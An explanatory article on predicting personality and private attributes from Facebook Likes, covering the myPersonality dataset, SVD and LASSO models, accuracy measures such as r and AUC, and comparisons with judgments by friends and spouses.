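# Predicting personality from Facebook Likes and other social-media traces, and how well the predictions transfer

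## Traits, questionnaires and digital traces

Personality prediction from digital traces means estimating someone's personality from records of their online behaviour, such as the pages they like, the accounts they follow, the words they post and the songs they play. Researchers collect these traces from people who have also completed a personality questionnaire, fit a statistical model that predicts the questionnaire scores from the traces, and then apply the model to other people. The survey *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025) dates the field to 2005, when researchers first classified personality automatically from written text. The field drew much wider attention after 2013, when Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel estimated traits from Facebook Likes, which users click to show approval of a page for a band, brand, cause or phrase.

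A claim that the method works elsewhere can mean two things. Researchers may collect new traces and questionnaire scores on another platform and fit a new model there, called a retrained model. Or they may apply an existing model to another platform, population or period without collecting new scores, in which case it is called a ported model. Good results from retrained models would show that personality leaves signs in many places, and good results from ported models would also show that the signs are largely the same from place to place.

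### Five traits and a questionnaire

Most of these studies predict the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists derived by sorting thousands of everyday words for character into groups that vary together. The short definitions here follow *Computational Personality Recognition in Social Media*, by Farnadi, Sitaraman and colleagues. The examples are only illustrations.

- Openness is curiosity about ideas, art and novelty. Someone high in it orders the dish they cannot pronounce.
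- Conscientiousness is a preference for order and planning: the colleague who files the expenses the day after the trip.
- Extraversion is a pull towards company and stimulation. An extravert comes home from a wedding knowing everyone at the next table.
- Agreeableness is a concern for getting on with people. A highly agreeable person swaps shifts whenever a colleague asks, perhaps too often.
- Neuroticism is proneness to worry, anger and low mood, as in lying awake over a curt email. Many researchers score the same trait in the opposite direction and name it emotional stability.

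Each trait is a continuous scale, so people are more or less extraverted rather than either extraverts or introverts. The five-part structure has appeared in many languages and countries, although *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* notes that some researchers find no support for openness in Chinese, Japanese and Philippine cultures.

Psychologists measure the traits by asking people about themselves. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire items, offers a sample form with 50 statements, ten for each trait. Respondents rate each statement on a five-step scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". "Am the life of the party" counts towards extraversion, and "Don't talk a lot" counts against it. Answers to statements that count towards a trait score from 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate", and the scoring is reversed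 for statements that count against it. Someone who rates "Am the life of the party" moderately accurate (4 points) and "Don't talk a lot" very inaccurate (5 points) gets 9 points from the two. The person's self-report score for extraversion is the sum over all ten extraversion statements, which can range from 10 to 50.

A personality questionnaire score has no natural unit. A score of 34 is meaningful only in comparison with other people's scores, so nearly all research in this field concerns how people rank and differ rather than absolute amounts. The score is also based on how people describe themselves, and they tend to present themselves favorably.

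### The correlation r

Suppose a model has predicted extraversion for six people who also took the ten-statement test. The numbers here are invented.

| Person | Self-report score | Predicted score | Self-report minus average | Predicted minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 29 | −13 | −2 | 26 |
| B | 24 | 34 | −7 | 3 | −21 |
| C | 29 | 27 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| D | 33 | 31 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
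| E | 38 | 30 | 7 | −1 | −7 |
| F | 44 | 35 | 13 | 4 | 52 |

Both columns of scores average 31. Where the model places someone on the correct side of the average, the product in the last column is positive, and where it places them on the wrong side the product is negative. The correlation r adds up these products and divides by a term for the spread of each column, so that the result always falls between −1 and 1:

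$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here the products sum to 58 and the divisor is about 143, so r is 0.41. An r of 0 would mean no linear relation between prediction and self-report, and an r of 1 would mean a perfect one.

With an r of 0.41, the model places the most and least outgoing of the six people roughly correctly, but it predicts a below-average score for E, the second most outgoing, and a higher score for B than for anyone except F. It orders ten of the fifteen possible pairs correctly, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. The predictions range only from 27 to 35, while the real scores range from 18 to 44, but r does not reflect this difference in spread. It would also stay the same if ten points were added to every prediction. A model can therefore keep its r in a new population and still give scores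 that are too high or too low overall.

### How well the questionnaire measures

Psychologists use the same statistic to check the questionnaire itself. To measure its test-retest reliability, they give it to the same people twice and correlate the two sets of scores. If the sittings are too close together, people may repeat answers they remember, and if they are too far apart, the people may have changed. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) had 416 people answer a 100-item questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart. It measures the HEXACO, a six-trait model related to the Big Five. The median retest correlation was 0.88 for the broad traits but only 0.65 for single items, because a trait score combines many items and some of the random errors in individual answers cancel out.

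Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, give stability coefficients of 0.674 to 0.851 for the Big Five, depending on the trait and the questionnaire. An older study, *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment*, pooled 848 stability coefficients and found averages from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.76 for extraversion. A person's score therefore varies somewhat between tests even when their personality has not changed.

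This limits what any model can achieve. The tutorial *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* gives the rule of thumb that no variable correlates with another more strongly than with itself. In the standard theory of test scores, the exact ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is a little higher. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75 and the predictions contain no random error, the highest expected r is √0.75, or about 0.87. Researchers sometimes divide an observed r by this ceiling to estimate what it would have been with error-free measures. This correction would raise the 0.41 from the table to 0.47. The corrected figure estimates the correlation with the underlying trait, and the correction doesn't change the accuracy of the predictions for A to F.

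A highly reliable score can still be inaccurate. Someone who flatters themselves in the same way both times they take a questionnaire gets a very reliable score, and a model that predicts that score well reproduces the flattery.

### Testing on people the model has not seen

Facebook has an enormous number of pages, and most users have liked only a tiny share of them. Suppose one participant in a study scored 48 for extraversion and was the only person in the data who liked the page of a village brass band. The fitting procedure can add a large bonus for that page and match the participant's score exactly, even if liking brass bands is unrelated to extraversion. With enough rare pages, a model can match every score in its training data and still be useless for predicting the scores of new people. This failure is called overfitting.

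Researchers guard against this with cross-validation. They divide the participants into, say, ten groups, fit the model on nine of them, and predict the scores of the tenth. They repeat this with each group left out in turn, so that every participant's prediction comes from a model fitted without their data. The r between these predictions and the self-report scores estimates how well the model predicts the scores of people it was not fitted on.

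The training and test data must contain different people, which is easy to get wrong. Novikov and colleagues describe a well-known collection of 10,000 short video clips with personality ratings, cut from a little over 3,000 longer videos. More than 80% of the clips in its validation and test sets come from videos that also supplied clips to the training set, so a model can score well partly by recognising a face or a room. Novikov and colleagues also reviewed 220 recent papers and found that only 20% reported separate training, validation and testing phases. Some of the others may have kept the phases separate without reporting it, but readers cannot tell which.

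All ten groups in the cross-validation come from one dataset, and so from one platform, one recruitment method and one period. A good result is evidence that the model works for new people of the same sort. Even faultless cross-validation can't show whether the model would work if ported to another platform, a sample recruited differently or another period.

### Why behaviour carries signs of a trait

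The idea of judging people from what they leave behind is older than social media. In *A room with a cue*, Gosling, Ko and colleagues (2002) had observers rate the occupants of offices and bedrooms from the rooms alone. They compared those ratings with the occupants' own and with those of peers, and related both to physical features of the rooms. Independent observers formed similar impressions. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, which reviews this work, reports that conscientiousness was associated with neat rooms and openness with distinctive, unconventional ones.

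Psychologists in this field distinguish two ways a room can reflect its occupant's traits. An identity claim is something the occupant displays to tell visitors, or themselves, who they are, such as a poster of a political hero. Behavioural residue is what the occupant's habits leave behind without any such intention, such as a stack of overdue library books. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review, extends the idea of residue to the internet, with web browsing histories as an example.

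A Like is partly an identity claim and partly residue of behaviour. Stillwell and Kosinski recall that liking a page was always public before 2013, which makes it look like an identity claim. Many early Likes also began as self-description. According to Kosinski, Matz and colleagues (2015), in *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences*, users originally typed their favourite activities and interests into free-text fields, and Facebook converted those entries into Likes after 2009. But few people who like a band's page are thinking about how it fits with the other pages on their list, so the pattern across the list is closer to residue. Kosinski and colleagues also point out that a Like for a musician is usually a proxy for behaviour elsewhere, such as listening to the songs.

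Identity claims can be evidence of personality, even though people can claim what they please. The same article cites a 2010 study by Back and colleagues, which found that Facebook profiles reflected their owners' actual personalities rather than idealised ones. The article suggests one reason is that friends who know someone offline can challenge a false front. A harder problem is that Facebook decides which pages and posts a user sees. Every list of Likes therefore partly reflects what the platform's algorithms promoted, and nobody outside the company knows how much.

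Each sign is weak evidence of a trait. A desk may be tidy because its owner is conscientious or because someone else cleaned it. Psychologists describe this with Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which an observer sees only cues, each linked to the trait by a probability. Researchers who predict personality from digital traces hope that many weak cues add up. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2013) provide good evidence that such cues exist. In *Manifestations of user personality in website choice and behaviour*, they studied over a third of a million users and found links between questionnaire scores and both website choices and features of Facebook profiles.

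### The myPersonality project

To fit a model, researchers need traces and questionnaire scores from the same people, in large numbers. For a decade, the main source of such data was a Facebook app called myPersonality. David Stillwell made it in the summer of 2007, between his undergraduate degree and his doctorate, so that his Facebook friends could take a personality test. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015) give the number of these friends as 50 on their *myPersonality Project website*, but a journal article they wrote with Matz and others that year gives it as 150. The app spread to friends of friends, and six million people had taken one of its questionnaires by 2012, when Stillwell and Kosinski closed it because they lacked time to maintain it.

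Users could choose among 25 tests, from a short life-satisfaction scale to a 300-item personality inventory that took up to an hour. The main Big Five questionnaire had up to 100 items, but users could stop after 20 and still see a result. They were not paid beyond receiving their results. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre argues that this gave people a reason to answer honestly, and the data partly support this. Kosinski and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.91 for the 100-item form, against 0.89 in the sample used to standardise it. Reliability here means internal consistency, the agreement among answers within one sitting, so it is not comparable with the retest values above. The app also invited users to have friends rate their personality, which spread the app further and gave the researchers ratings from people who knew the participants.

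After taking a test, users could donate their Facebook data by accepting a consent statement and then confirming again through Facebook. About 40% agreed according to the project website, or about 30% (over two million people) according to the 2015 article. A donation could include Likes, status updates, demographic details, the network of friends, and work and education history. Stillwell and Kosinski removed names and Facebook identifiers and shared the data with other academics for non-commercial research. By 2018, according to SC Magazine, more than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions had registered for access.

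Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the data in April 2018, citing the burden of vetting projects and complying with regulations. That month they learned that a collaborator's login details had been in a public code repository, and in May a *New Scientist* investigation publicized the lapse. Facebook banned the app that August and estimated that four million people had installed it. Stillwell told Fortune (2018) that banning an app that had been out of use since 2012 was "nonsensical and purely for PR reasons".

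All this happened during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook data through an app by the Cambridge academic Aleksandr Kogan. The two affairs are easy to confuse, and Kogan did have access to myPersonality data for academic projects in 2013 and 2014. Stillwell and Kosinski write that they refused his 2014 offer to include the data in his work with the consultancy. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics* says that the university obtained formal assurances from him about the myPersonality data.

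Much of the research depends on this one collection, myPersonality. Novikov and colleagues call it the largest dataset in personality prediction, and one paper in their review used 115,864 of its English-language users with Big Five scores. The most reused dataset in their sample, with almost 30 papers, was a small extract from it that the organisers of a 2013 workshop released, containing the status updates and network measures of 250 users. The 2013 Likes study, the best-known work on the language of status updates and the 2015 comparison of computer and human judges all used myPersonality too. These papers therefore describe the same pool of volunteers, who came to a free personality test through their friends, on one website, between 2007 and 2012. Agreement among them is weaker support for the general claim than it would be if each had studied different people, and since 2018 new researchers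 have been unable to request the full data to check the findings.

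## How a model turns Facebook Likes into a trait score

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known study of this kind. It used standard statistical methods to try to predict people's personality, intelligence, politics, sexual orientation and other attributes from their Likes alone. Its sample was 58,466 US volunteers from myPersonality.

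### A table of ones and zeros

The data form a table with a row for each of the 58,466 users and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contains 1 if the user liked that page and 0 if not. Only about 10 million of the roughly 3.3 billion cells, or 0.3%, contain a 1. A zero is hard to interpret, because the user may dislike the page, not care about it or never have seen it.

Here is a miniature version, with invented people, pages and extraversion scores.

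| User | Karaoke Nights | Beach Parties | Road Trips | Chess Puzzles | Library Cats | Extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| Ella | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 28 |
| Finn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |

Linear regression gives each page a weight and predicts a user's score by adding the weights of the pages they liked to a starting value. With a starting value of 30 and weights of 1, 4, 5, −2 and −6, the predictions match all six scores exactly. For example, Ben's predicted score is 30 + 4 + 5 = 39.

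That perfect fit is overfitting, since a regression with six adjustable numbers can match any six scores. The real data have the same problem, because there are 55,814 pages to weight and only 54,373 users with personality scores. The table therefore needs to be simplified before the regression is run.

### Singular-value decomposition

Kosinski and colleagues simplified the table of users and Likes with singular-value decomposition (SVD), which replaces its thousands of columns with a small number of components. Each component is a list of page weights, and a user's score on it is the sum of the weights of the pages they liked. SVD chooses the first list to maximize the sum of the users' squared scores, with the squared weights fixed to sum to 1. It chooses each later list in the same way, but the list must also be orthogonal to every earlier one, meaning that multiplying the two lists page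 by page and adding the products gives zero.

In practice, pages that the same people like get large weights on the same component. In the miniature table, the first component has weights of 0.50, 0.71 and 0.50 for Karaoke Nights, Beach Parties and Road Trips, and zero for the other two pages. The second has weights of 0.71 for both Chess Puzzles and Library Cats. Ana and Ben both score 1.21 on the first component, and Cleo scores 1.71. On the second, Dev scores 1.41, and Ella and Finn score 0.71 each. The five columns have become two, and Ana and Ben now have identical scores although they share only one page.

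In matrix notation, where X is the table and k is the number of components kept, the decomposition is

$$X \approx U_k \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}, \qquad C = X V_k$$

The columns of V contain the page weights, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the size of each component. U contains the users' positions on the components at a standard scale, and C contains the component scores used in the example. Kosinski and colleagues kept 100 components, so each user's row shrank from 55,814 numbers to 100. They kept only 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and whether a user's parents had stayed together, because they had this information for fewer people.

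Omelianenko (2017), in *Applying Deep Machine Learning for psycho-demographic profiling of Internet users*, varied the number of components on a public sample of the myPersonality data. For most attributes, accuracy rose quickly at first and levelled off at around 50 components. Predictions of openness, extraversion and agreeableness improved slightly with more components.

### Regression on the components

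The next step is a linear regression with the components in place of the pages. For user i, the predicted score is

$$\hat{y}_i = \alpha + \beta_1 C_{i1} + \beta_2 C_{i2} + \dots + \beta_k C_{ik}$$

α is the starting value, and each β is the change in the prediction per unit of a component. The regression finds the α and β values that minimize the total squared error. For the six invented users, α is about 30, and β is 5.9 for the first component and −5.6 for the second. The predictions are 37 for Ana and Ben, 40 for Cleo, 22 for Dev, and 26 for Ella and Finn.

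Since every component is a weighted sum of pages, the score can be rewritten with one weight per page. Karaoke Nights gets a weight of 5.9 × 0.50, or about 2.9. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) rebuilt the procedure on 164,883 US users and wrote a user's score this way, as the sum of the weights of the Likes on their profile.

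For attributes with two categories, such as gender, Kosinski and colleagues used logistic regression. It computes the same kind of sum and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_1 C_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k C_{ik})}}$$

They tested both kinds of model with 10-fold cross-validation. Their diagram of the method shows that they ran the SVD on all users first, so the people in each test group had already helped shape the components. Discussing a different Facebook study with 279 users, Idani (2017) warns in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Assessment of individual differences in online social networks using machine learning* that this order can inflate accuracy. The risk is probably small here, because the SVD uses no questionnaire scores and one person in 58,466 barely affects the components.

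### LASSO regression directly on Likes

SVD takes no account of the trait. The same 100 components serve for openness, age and politics, and a group of pages that says a lot about one trait may be spread thinly over many components. Youyou and colleagues used a different method in 2015, when they compared computer predictions with the judgments of friends and family. Their method, LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), goes back to giving each page its own weight but adds a penalty for using weights at all. It minimises

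$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \alpha - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is the squared error, where x is 1 if user i liked page j. The second is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the researcher usually chooses λ by cross-validation. A page keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second, so a large λ sets most weights to exactly zero. With λ = 2, the miniature table gives the weights in the last row here.

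| Method | Starting value | Karaoke Nights | Beach Parties | Road Trips | Chess Puzzles | Library Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression on pages | 30 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 | −6 |
| SVD, two components | 30 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| LASSO, λ = 2 | 28 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | −4 |

SVD gives Karaoke Nights and Road Trips the same weight because they overlap with other pages in the same way, even though Road Trips fans have higher scores. LASSO uses that difference, dropping Karaoke Nights and putting more weight on Beach Parties, which everyone who likes Karaoke Nights also likes. For a new user who likes Road Trips and Chess Puzzles, plain regression predicts 33, SVD predicts 29 and LASSO predicts 31.5.

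Dropping pages loses information about some users. Idani gives the example of Facebook pages for UK Labour Party politicians, which tend to share fans. A method that keeps one of these pages to represent the rest will miss anyone who liked only the others.

Idani says that LASSO improved on SVD. The average r across the five traits was 0.34 in the 2013 study, which used SVD, and 0.55 in the figures Idani quotes from the 2015 study, which used LASSO. But the 2015 figures are for users with more than 200 Likes, while the 2013 study included people with a single Like, so the difference in method can't explain the whole gap.

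### What the 2013 model predicted

Results for numeric attributes are correlations between the predicted and measured values. Results for two-group attributes are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The separate figures for agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness come from Idani's thesis.

| Numeric attribute | r | Two-group attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.75 | African American or Caucasian American | 0.95 |
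| Density of friendship network | 0.52 | Male or female | 0.93 |
| Number of Facebook friends | 0.47 | Gay or heterosexual (men) | 0.88 |
| Openness | 0.43 | Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Intelligence | 0.39 | Lesbian or heterosexual (women) | 0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 0.65 to 0.73 |
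| Neuroticism | 0.30 | Parents together until the user was 21 | 0.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | | |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.17 | | |

The model did much better on demographics than on personality. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of computing methods in psychology, notes that an r of 0.40 means the predictions and the test scores share only 16% of their variance (0.40 squared). The sample sizes also differed widely. Over 54,000 people had Big Five scores, but only 1,350 had taken the intelligence test and 766 had answered the question about their parents.

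Omelianenko's rerun gives some idea of how stable the personality figures are. The public sample has 110,728 US users and 1.58 million different Likes. Omelianenko kept only Likes with at least 150 users and users with at least 50 Likes, which left 19,742 users and 8,523 Likes. With 50 components, r was 0.44 for openness, 0.30 for extraversion, 0.29 for neuroticism, 0.26 for conscientiousness and 0.24 for agreeableness. The figure for openness was close to the original, but the one for extraversion was a quarter lower. Looser cut-offs made the predictions worse. Both samples come from myPersonality, so the rerun checks only the procedure.

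Sinan Aral, an expert on social networks then at New York University, said in Science News when the study appeared that its methods were sound but that the researchers hadn't compared their model with any simpler one. Someone's age, gender and home state might predict their politics just as well. The same question applies to personality. Women score higher than men on average for agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Likes model is very good at telling women from men, so it could get some of its accuracy on those traits by detecting gender.

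### What "88% of cases" means

According to the abstract of the 2013 paper, the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". In a press release, the University of Cambridge called the models "88% accurate for determining male sexuality", and Science News wrote that the computer "correctly identified gay men 88 percent of the time". The Science News statement is wrong, and the press release is easy to misread in the same way.

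The 88% figure is an AUC, or area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve. Kosinski and colleagues explain in the body of the paper that this is equivalent to how often the model ranks a pair correctly. If one gay man and one heterosexual man are picked at random, the model gives the gay man the higher probability of being gay 88% of the time. Outside a study, nobody gets to work with pairs in which exactly one man is known to be gay.

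The share of men a model classifies correctly depends on how common each group is. In this sample, 4.3% of men were labelled homosexual because their Facebook profiles listed them as interested only in men. A model that called every man heterosexual would therefore classify 95.7% of them correctly, but its AUC would be 0.5.

Suppose 43 of 1,000 men from the sample are labelled gay. Suppose also that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.88. A cut-off low enough to flag half of the gay men, about 21, would also flag about 46 of the 957 heterosexual men, so roughly two in three flagged men would be heterosexual. Lowering the cut-off would flag more gay men but increase that proportion.

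Eric Siegel, in Scientific American's *The Media’s Coverage of AI is Bogus*, criticizes researchers for calling the AUC "accuracy", which normally means the share of cases a model gets right. He is discussing a later study that predicted sexual orientation from photographs of faces with an AUC of 0.91. The 2013 paper does define its measure, but not in its abstract.

An AUC of 0.88 is still a strong result. About 32% of the men flagged in the example are gay, compared with 4.3% of all the men, which is valuable to an advertiser and could be dangerous in a country that persecutes gay people.

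### How accuracy grows with the number of Likes

The median user in the study had 68 Likes, but a minority with very long lists raised the average to 170. To test how the number of Likes affects accuracy, Kosinski and colleagues took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and made predictions from random subsets of 1 to 300 Likes. Even one random Like predicted gender, age and openness better than chance. Additional Likes improved accuracy steeply at first, then by less and less.

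A simple model reproduces this shape. Suppose each Like correlates a with the trait, any two Likes correlate c with each other, and the prediction weights all of them equally. The correlation between the trait and a prediction from n Likes is then

$$r(n) = \frac{a\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)c}}$$

If, to use invented values, each Like correlates with the trait at a = 0.05 and with every other Like at c = 0.01, a score based on one Like correlates with the trait at r = 0.05. With ten Likes r is 0.15, with 68 it is 0.32, and with 300 it is 0.43. It never passes 0.5, however many Likes are added, because Likes have things in common besides the trait, such as the user's age or their friends' tastes, and adding more Likes doesn't average these out.

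The curve describes heavy users with most of their Likes hidden. People who have only ever liked ten pages may differ from them, for instance because they liked all ten on the day they joined, so the model could predict their traits better or worse than the curve suggests.

### Curly fries and other obscure signals

Likes for "Science", "The Colbert Report" (a satirical news show), "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries" were among the best predictors of high intelligence. Kosinski and colleagues saw no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence, but the method only requires that people who liked a page differ on average from those who didn't. Fans of the "Hello Kitty" brand, for example, tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

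We can only guess why a page about fries came to have an unusually intelligent audience. One plausible explanation is that Likes spread between friends, who tend to be similar in education and age. If a page happens to become popular among students at a few universities, liking it becomes a sign of belonging to those circles. That link may not last, because the audience changes as the page spreads.

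Any single page's link with intelligence may also be due to chance. Even if none of the 55,814 Likes were related to intelligence, about 56 would show a link so strong that chance produces it only once in a thousand times. A list of the strongest predictors, drawn from 1,350 people, could well include a few of these chance links. The whole model's r of 0.39 is much less likely to be due to chance, because it comes from cross-validation.

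The model also relied on weak signals to predict sexual orientation. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage", so for most people the model used popular pages that gay users liked moderately more often than other users did, including "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives".

In the sample, 4.3% of men are labelled gay, so the odds that a given man has that label are about 0.045 to 1. Suppose a page is twice as popular among gay men as among heterosexual men. A Like for it doubles the odds to 0.09, a probability of 8%. Five such Likes double the odds five times, to 1.44, a probability of 59%, assuming that the five pages are independent given a man's orientation. If the same people tend to like all five, the later Likes add much less.

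Chen and colleagues measured how much the predictions depend on individual Likes. They took the 10% of users with the highest scores for an attribute and removed each user's most influential Likes, one at a time, until the user dropped out of that top tenth. This took an average of 4.4 Likes for extraversion and 6.7 for openness, although users had around 218 Likes each. A high score therefore often rests on a few strongly weighted pages. For the attribute "is gay", it took an average of 10.9 Likes for men in the top tenth who were labelled gay and 3.2 for those who were not, so the correct predictions had more evidence behind them.

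### Openness and the reliability of a short test

Kosinski and colleagues' boldest claim about personality is that a user's Likes are "roughly as informative" about openness as their personality test score. They based this on a correlation of 0.43 between predicted and self-reported openness scores, compared with the questionnaire's test-retest reliability of 0.50. The university's press release repeated the claim.

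Likes predict a person's openness score on this questionnaire almost as well as their score from an earlier sitting does, largely because the earlier score is such a poor guide. The study used the 20-item version of the myPersonality questionnaire, which has only four statements per trait, and the retest correlation of 0.50 for openness is low even for a test of that length. For a similar four-item openness scale, the IPIP website lists a correlation of 0.66 between sittings a year apart, and its figures for the other Big Five traits range from 0.62 to 0.75. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006), which introduced a 20-item questionnaire of this type, found retest correlations close to those of the 50-item test on which the questionnaire was based.

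The Likes model predicts questionnaire scores almost as well as a second sitting does, but a more reliable questionnaire would widen the gap by raising the retest correlation more than the model's. With a reliability of 0.50, the ceiling on r is about 0.71, and the model's correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.61. If the reliability were 0.66, the model's expected r would be 0.61 × √0.66, or about 0.49, against 0.66 for a second sitting. With the 0.88 that Henry and colleagues found for a 100-item test, the figures would be 0.57 and 0.88.

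These figures depend on the 0.50 reflecting only random error. The paper's main text doesn't give the time between the two sittings, and if it was long, some people's openness may have changed. For the other traits, Kosinski and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was only about half the questionnaire's reliability, so there is no near-tie to explain.

### The argument that Likes stand for other traces

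Kosinski and colleagues describe Likes as "a very generic class of digital records", similar to web searches, browsing histories and credit card purchases, and conclude that predictions like theirs are unlikely to be limited to Likes. Kosinski put it more strongly in the press release: "Similar predictions could be made from all manner of digital data".

A Like for a band gives much the same information as a record of playing its songs, searching for its name or following it on Twitter. Researchers have also predicted personality from music collections, personal websites and Twitter profiles, and age, gender and education from browsing logs. A large US retailer has used shopping records to predict which of its customers were pregnant.

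The analogy with Likes is weaker for purchases and searches. What people buy also depends on need, price and whom they are buying for. Searches are private, so they are less likely than Likes to be identity claims. The 2013 data contain only Likes, so they can't show whether these differences make other traces better or worse evidence of personality.

The argument also supports retraining a model on new data much more than reusing an existing one. It implies that a researcher who collected purchases and questionnaire scores from the same people could fit a useful model to them. But the 2013 model's weights apply to particular Facebook pages, such as "Thunderstorms", and credit card records don't contain Likes. The model can't produce a score from those records until someone matches purchases to pages, and even then, people who buy curly fries may have little in common with people who liked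 them on Facebook.

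## Computer judgments compared with those of friends, family and spouses

A correlation of 0.40 is hard to interpret without a familiar comparison. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) compared a Likes model's judgments with those of people who knew the person being judged. They concluded that the model did better than most of these people, and the news media widely repeated the claim.

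The sample was 86,220 myPersonality volunteers who had completed the 100-item Big Five questionnaire. Youyou and colleagues used LASSO regression to predict personality from Likes for 70,520 of them. The human judgments were ratings that the myPersonality app had collected from users' Facebook friends and relatives. According to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge press release, 17,622 participants had a rating from one such person and 14,410 had ratings from two. Each rater answered only ten questions, two for each trait. Rohrer, Egloff and colleagues (2017), who studied users of the same app in *In Your Eyes Only?*, explain that the app picked these questions at random from the 100 in the full test.

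Only about 1,900 people had both a prediction from Likes and a friend's rating, so the main figures for the computer and for friends come largely from different volunteers, though all used the same app.

No instrument measures personality directly, so psychologists can't check a person's or a computer's judgments against a known correct answer. Instead, they look for several kinds of evidence that agree. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter, calls this convergent validation. Youyou and colleagues checked whether a judgment agreed with the person's self-rating, whether two judges of the same person agreed with each other, and whether the judgment predicted other facts about the person's life. The computer did better than friends on all three.

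### Agreement with self-ratings

Averaged over the five traits, the computer's predictions correlated 0.56 with self-ratings, compared with 0.49 for friends' ratings and 0.58 for spouses'. The computer's accuracy rose with the number of Likes, passing that of an average work colleague at 10 Likes, a friend or housemate at 70, a parent or sibling at 150 and a spouse at 300.

Youyou and colleagues read the 0.56 off the accuracy curve at 227 Likes, the average per user in a separate sample from 2014, so it is not the model's average accuracy in the study. The typical user probably had far fewer Likes, as in the 2013 study, where the median was 68. By the thresholds above, a model with 68 Likes is about as accurate as a friend.

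Most of the figures for particular relationships come from an earlier meta-analysis of many studies, not from the Facebook ratings. So the comparison with spouses sets a curve from one group of volunteers against an average for couples in other studies who answered other questionnaires. The University of Cambridge says that the ratings collected through the app gave values similar to the older ones, which makes the comparison reasonable. But a difference of 0.02 between computers and spouses is too small to mean much when both the people and the questionnaires differ.

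The order of the relationships has more support. Rohrer and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones, in which ratings by spouses and dating partners agreed best with self-ratings, followed by those of friends, roommates and parents. Work colleagues did only slightly better than strangers, so the ten-Like threshold for matching an average colleague is less impressive than it sounds.

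One of the study's peer reviewers thought the media had oversold the result. In *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, published by Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests, the reviewer converts the correlations into percentages. If you rate yourself above the median on a trait, your friends will guess this correctly 74.5% of the time and the computer 78%.

These percentages equal 50% plus half the correlation, a rule for measures with only two categories. Trait scores are continuous. If they follow bell curves, the chance that a judge puts someone on the same side of the median as the self-rating does is

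$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

By this calculation, friends would place about 66% of people correctly and the computer about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference of about three people in every hundred still supports the reviewer's main point.

### The correction for unreliability

All these correlations are corrected ones. Youyou and colleagues divided each observed correlation by the ceiling that the two reliabilities impose:

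$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{self}} \times R_{\text{judge}}}}$$

R is the reliability of the self-report in one case and of the judge's rating in the other.

Rohrer and colleagues give figures that show what the correction does. They studied 10,437 myPersonality users aged 14 to 29 who had answered all 100 questions and had ratings from friends. The observed correlation between self-ratings and friends' ratings was 0.41 for extraversion, 0.34 for agreeableness, 0.33 for emotional stability, 0.31 for openness and 0.30 for conscientiousness, an average of 0.34. The reliability of the self-reports, measured by internal consistency, averaged 0.90. If the friends' two-question scores had a reliability of 0.53, the corrected correlation would be

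$$\frac{0.34}{\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.53}} = \frac{0.34}{0.69} = 0.49$$

which happens to be the figure in the 2015 paper.

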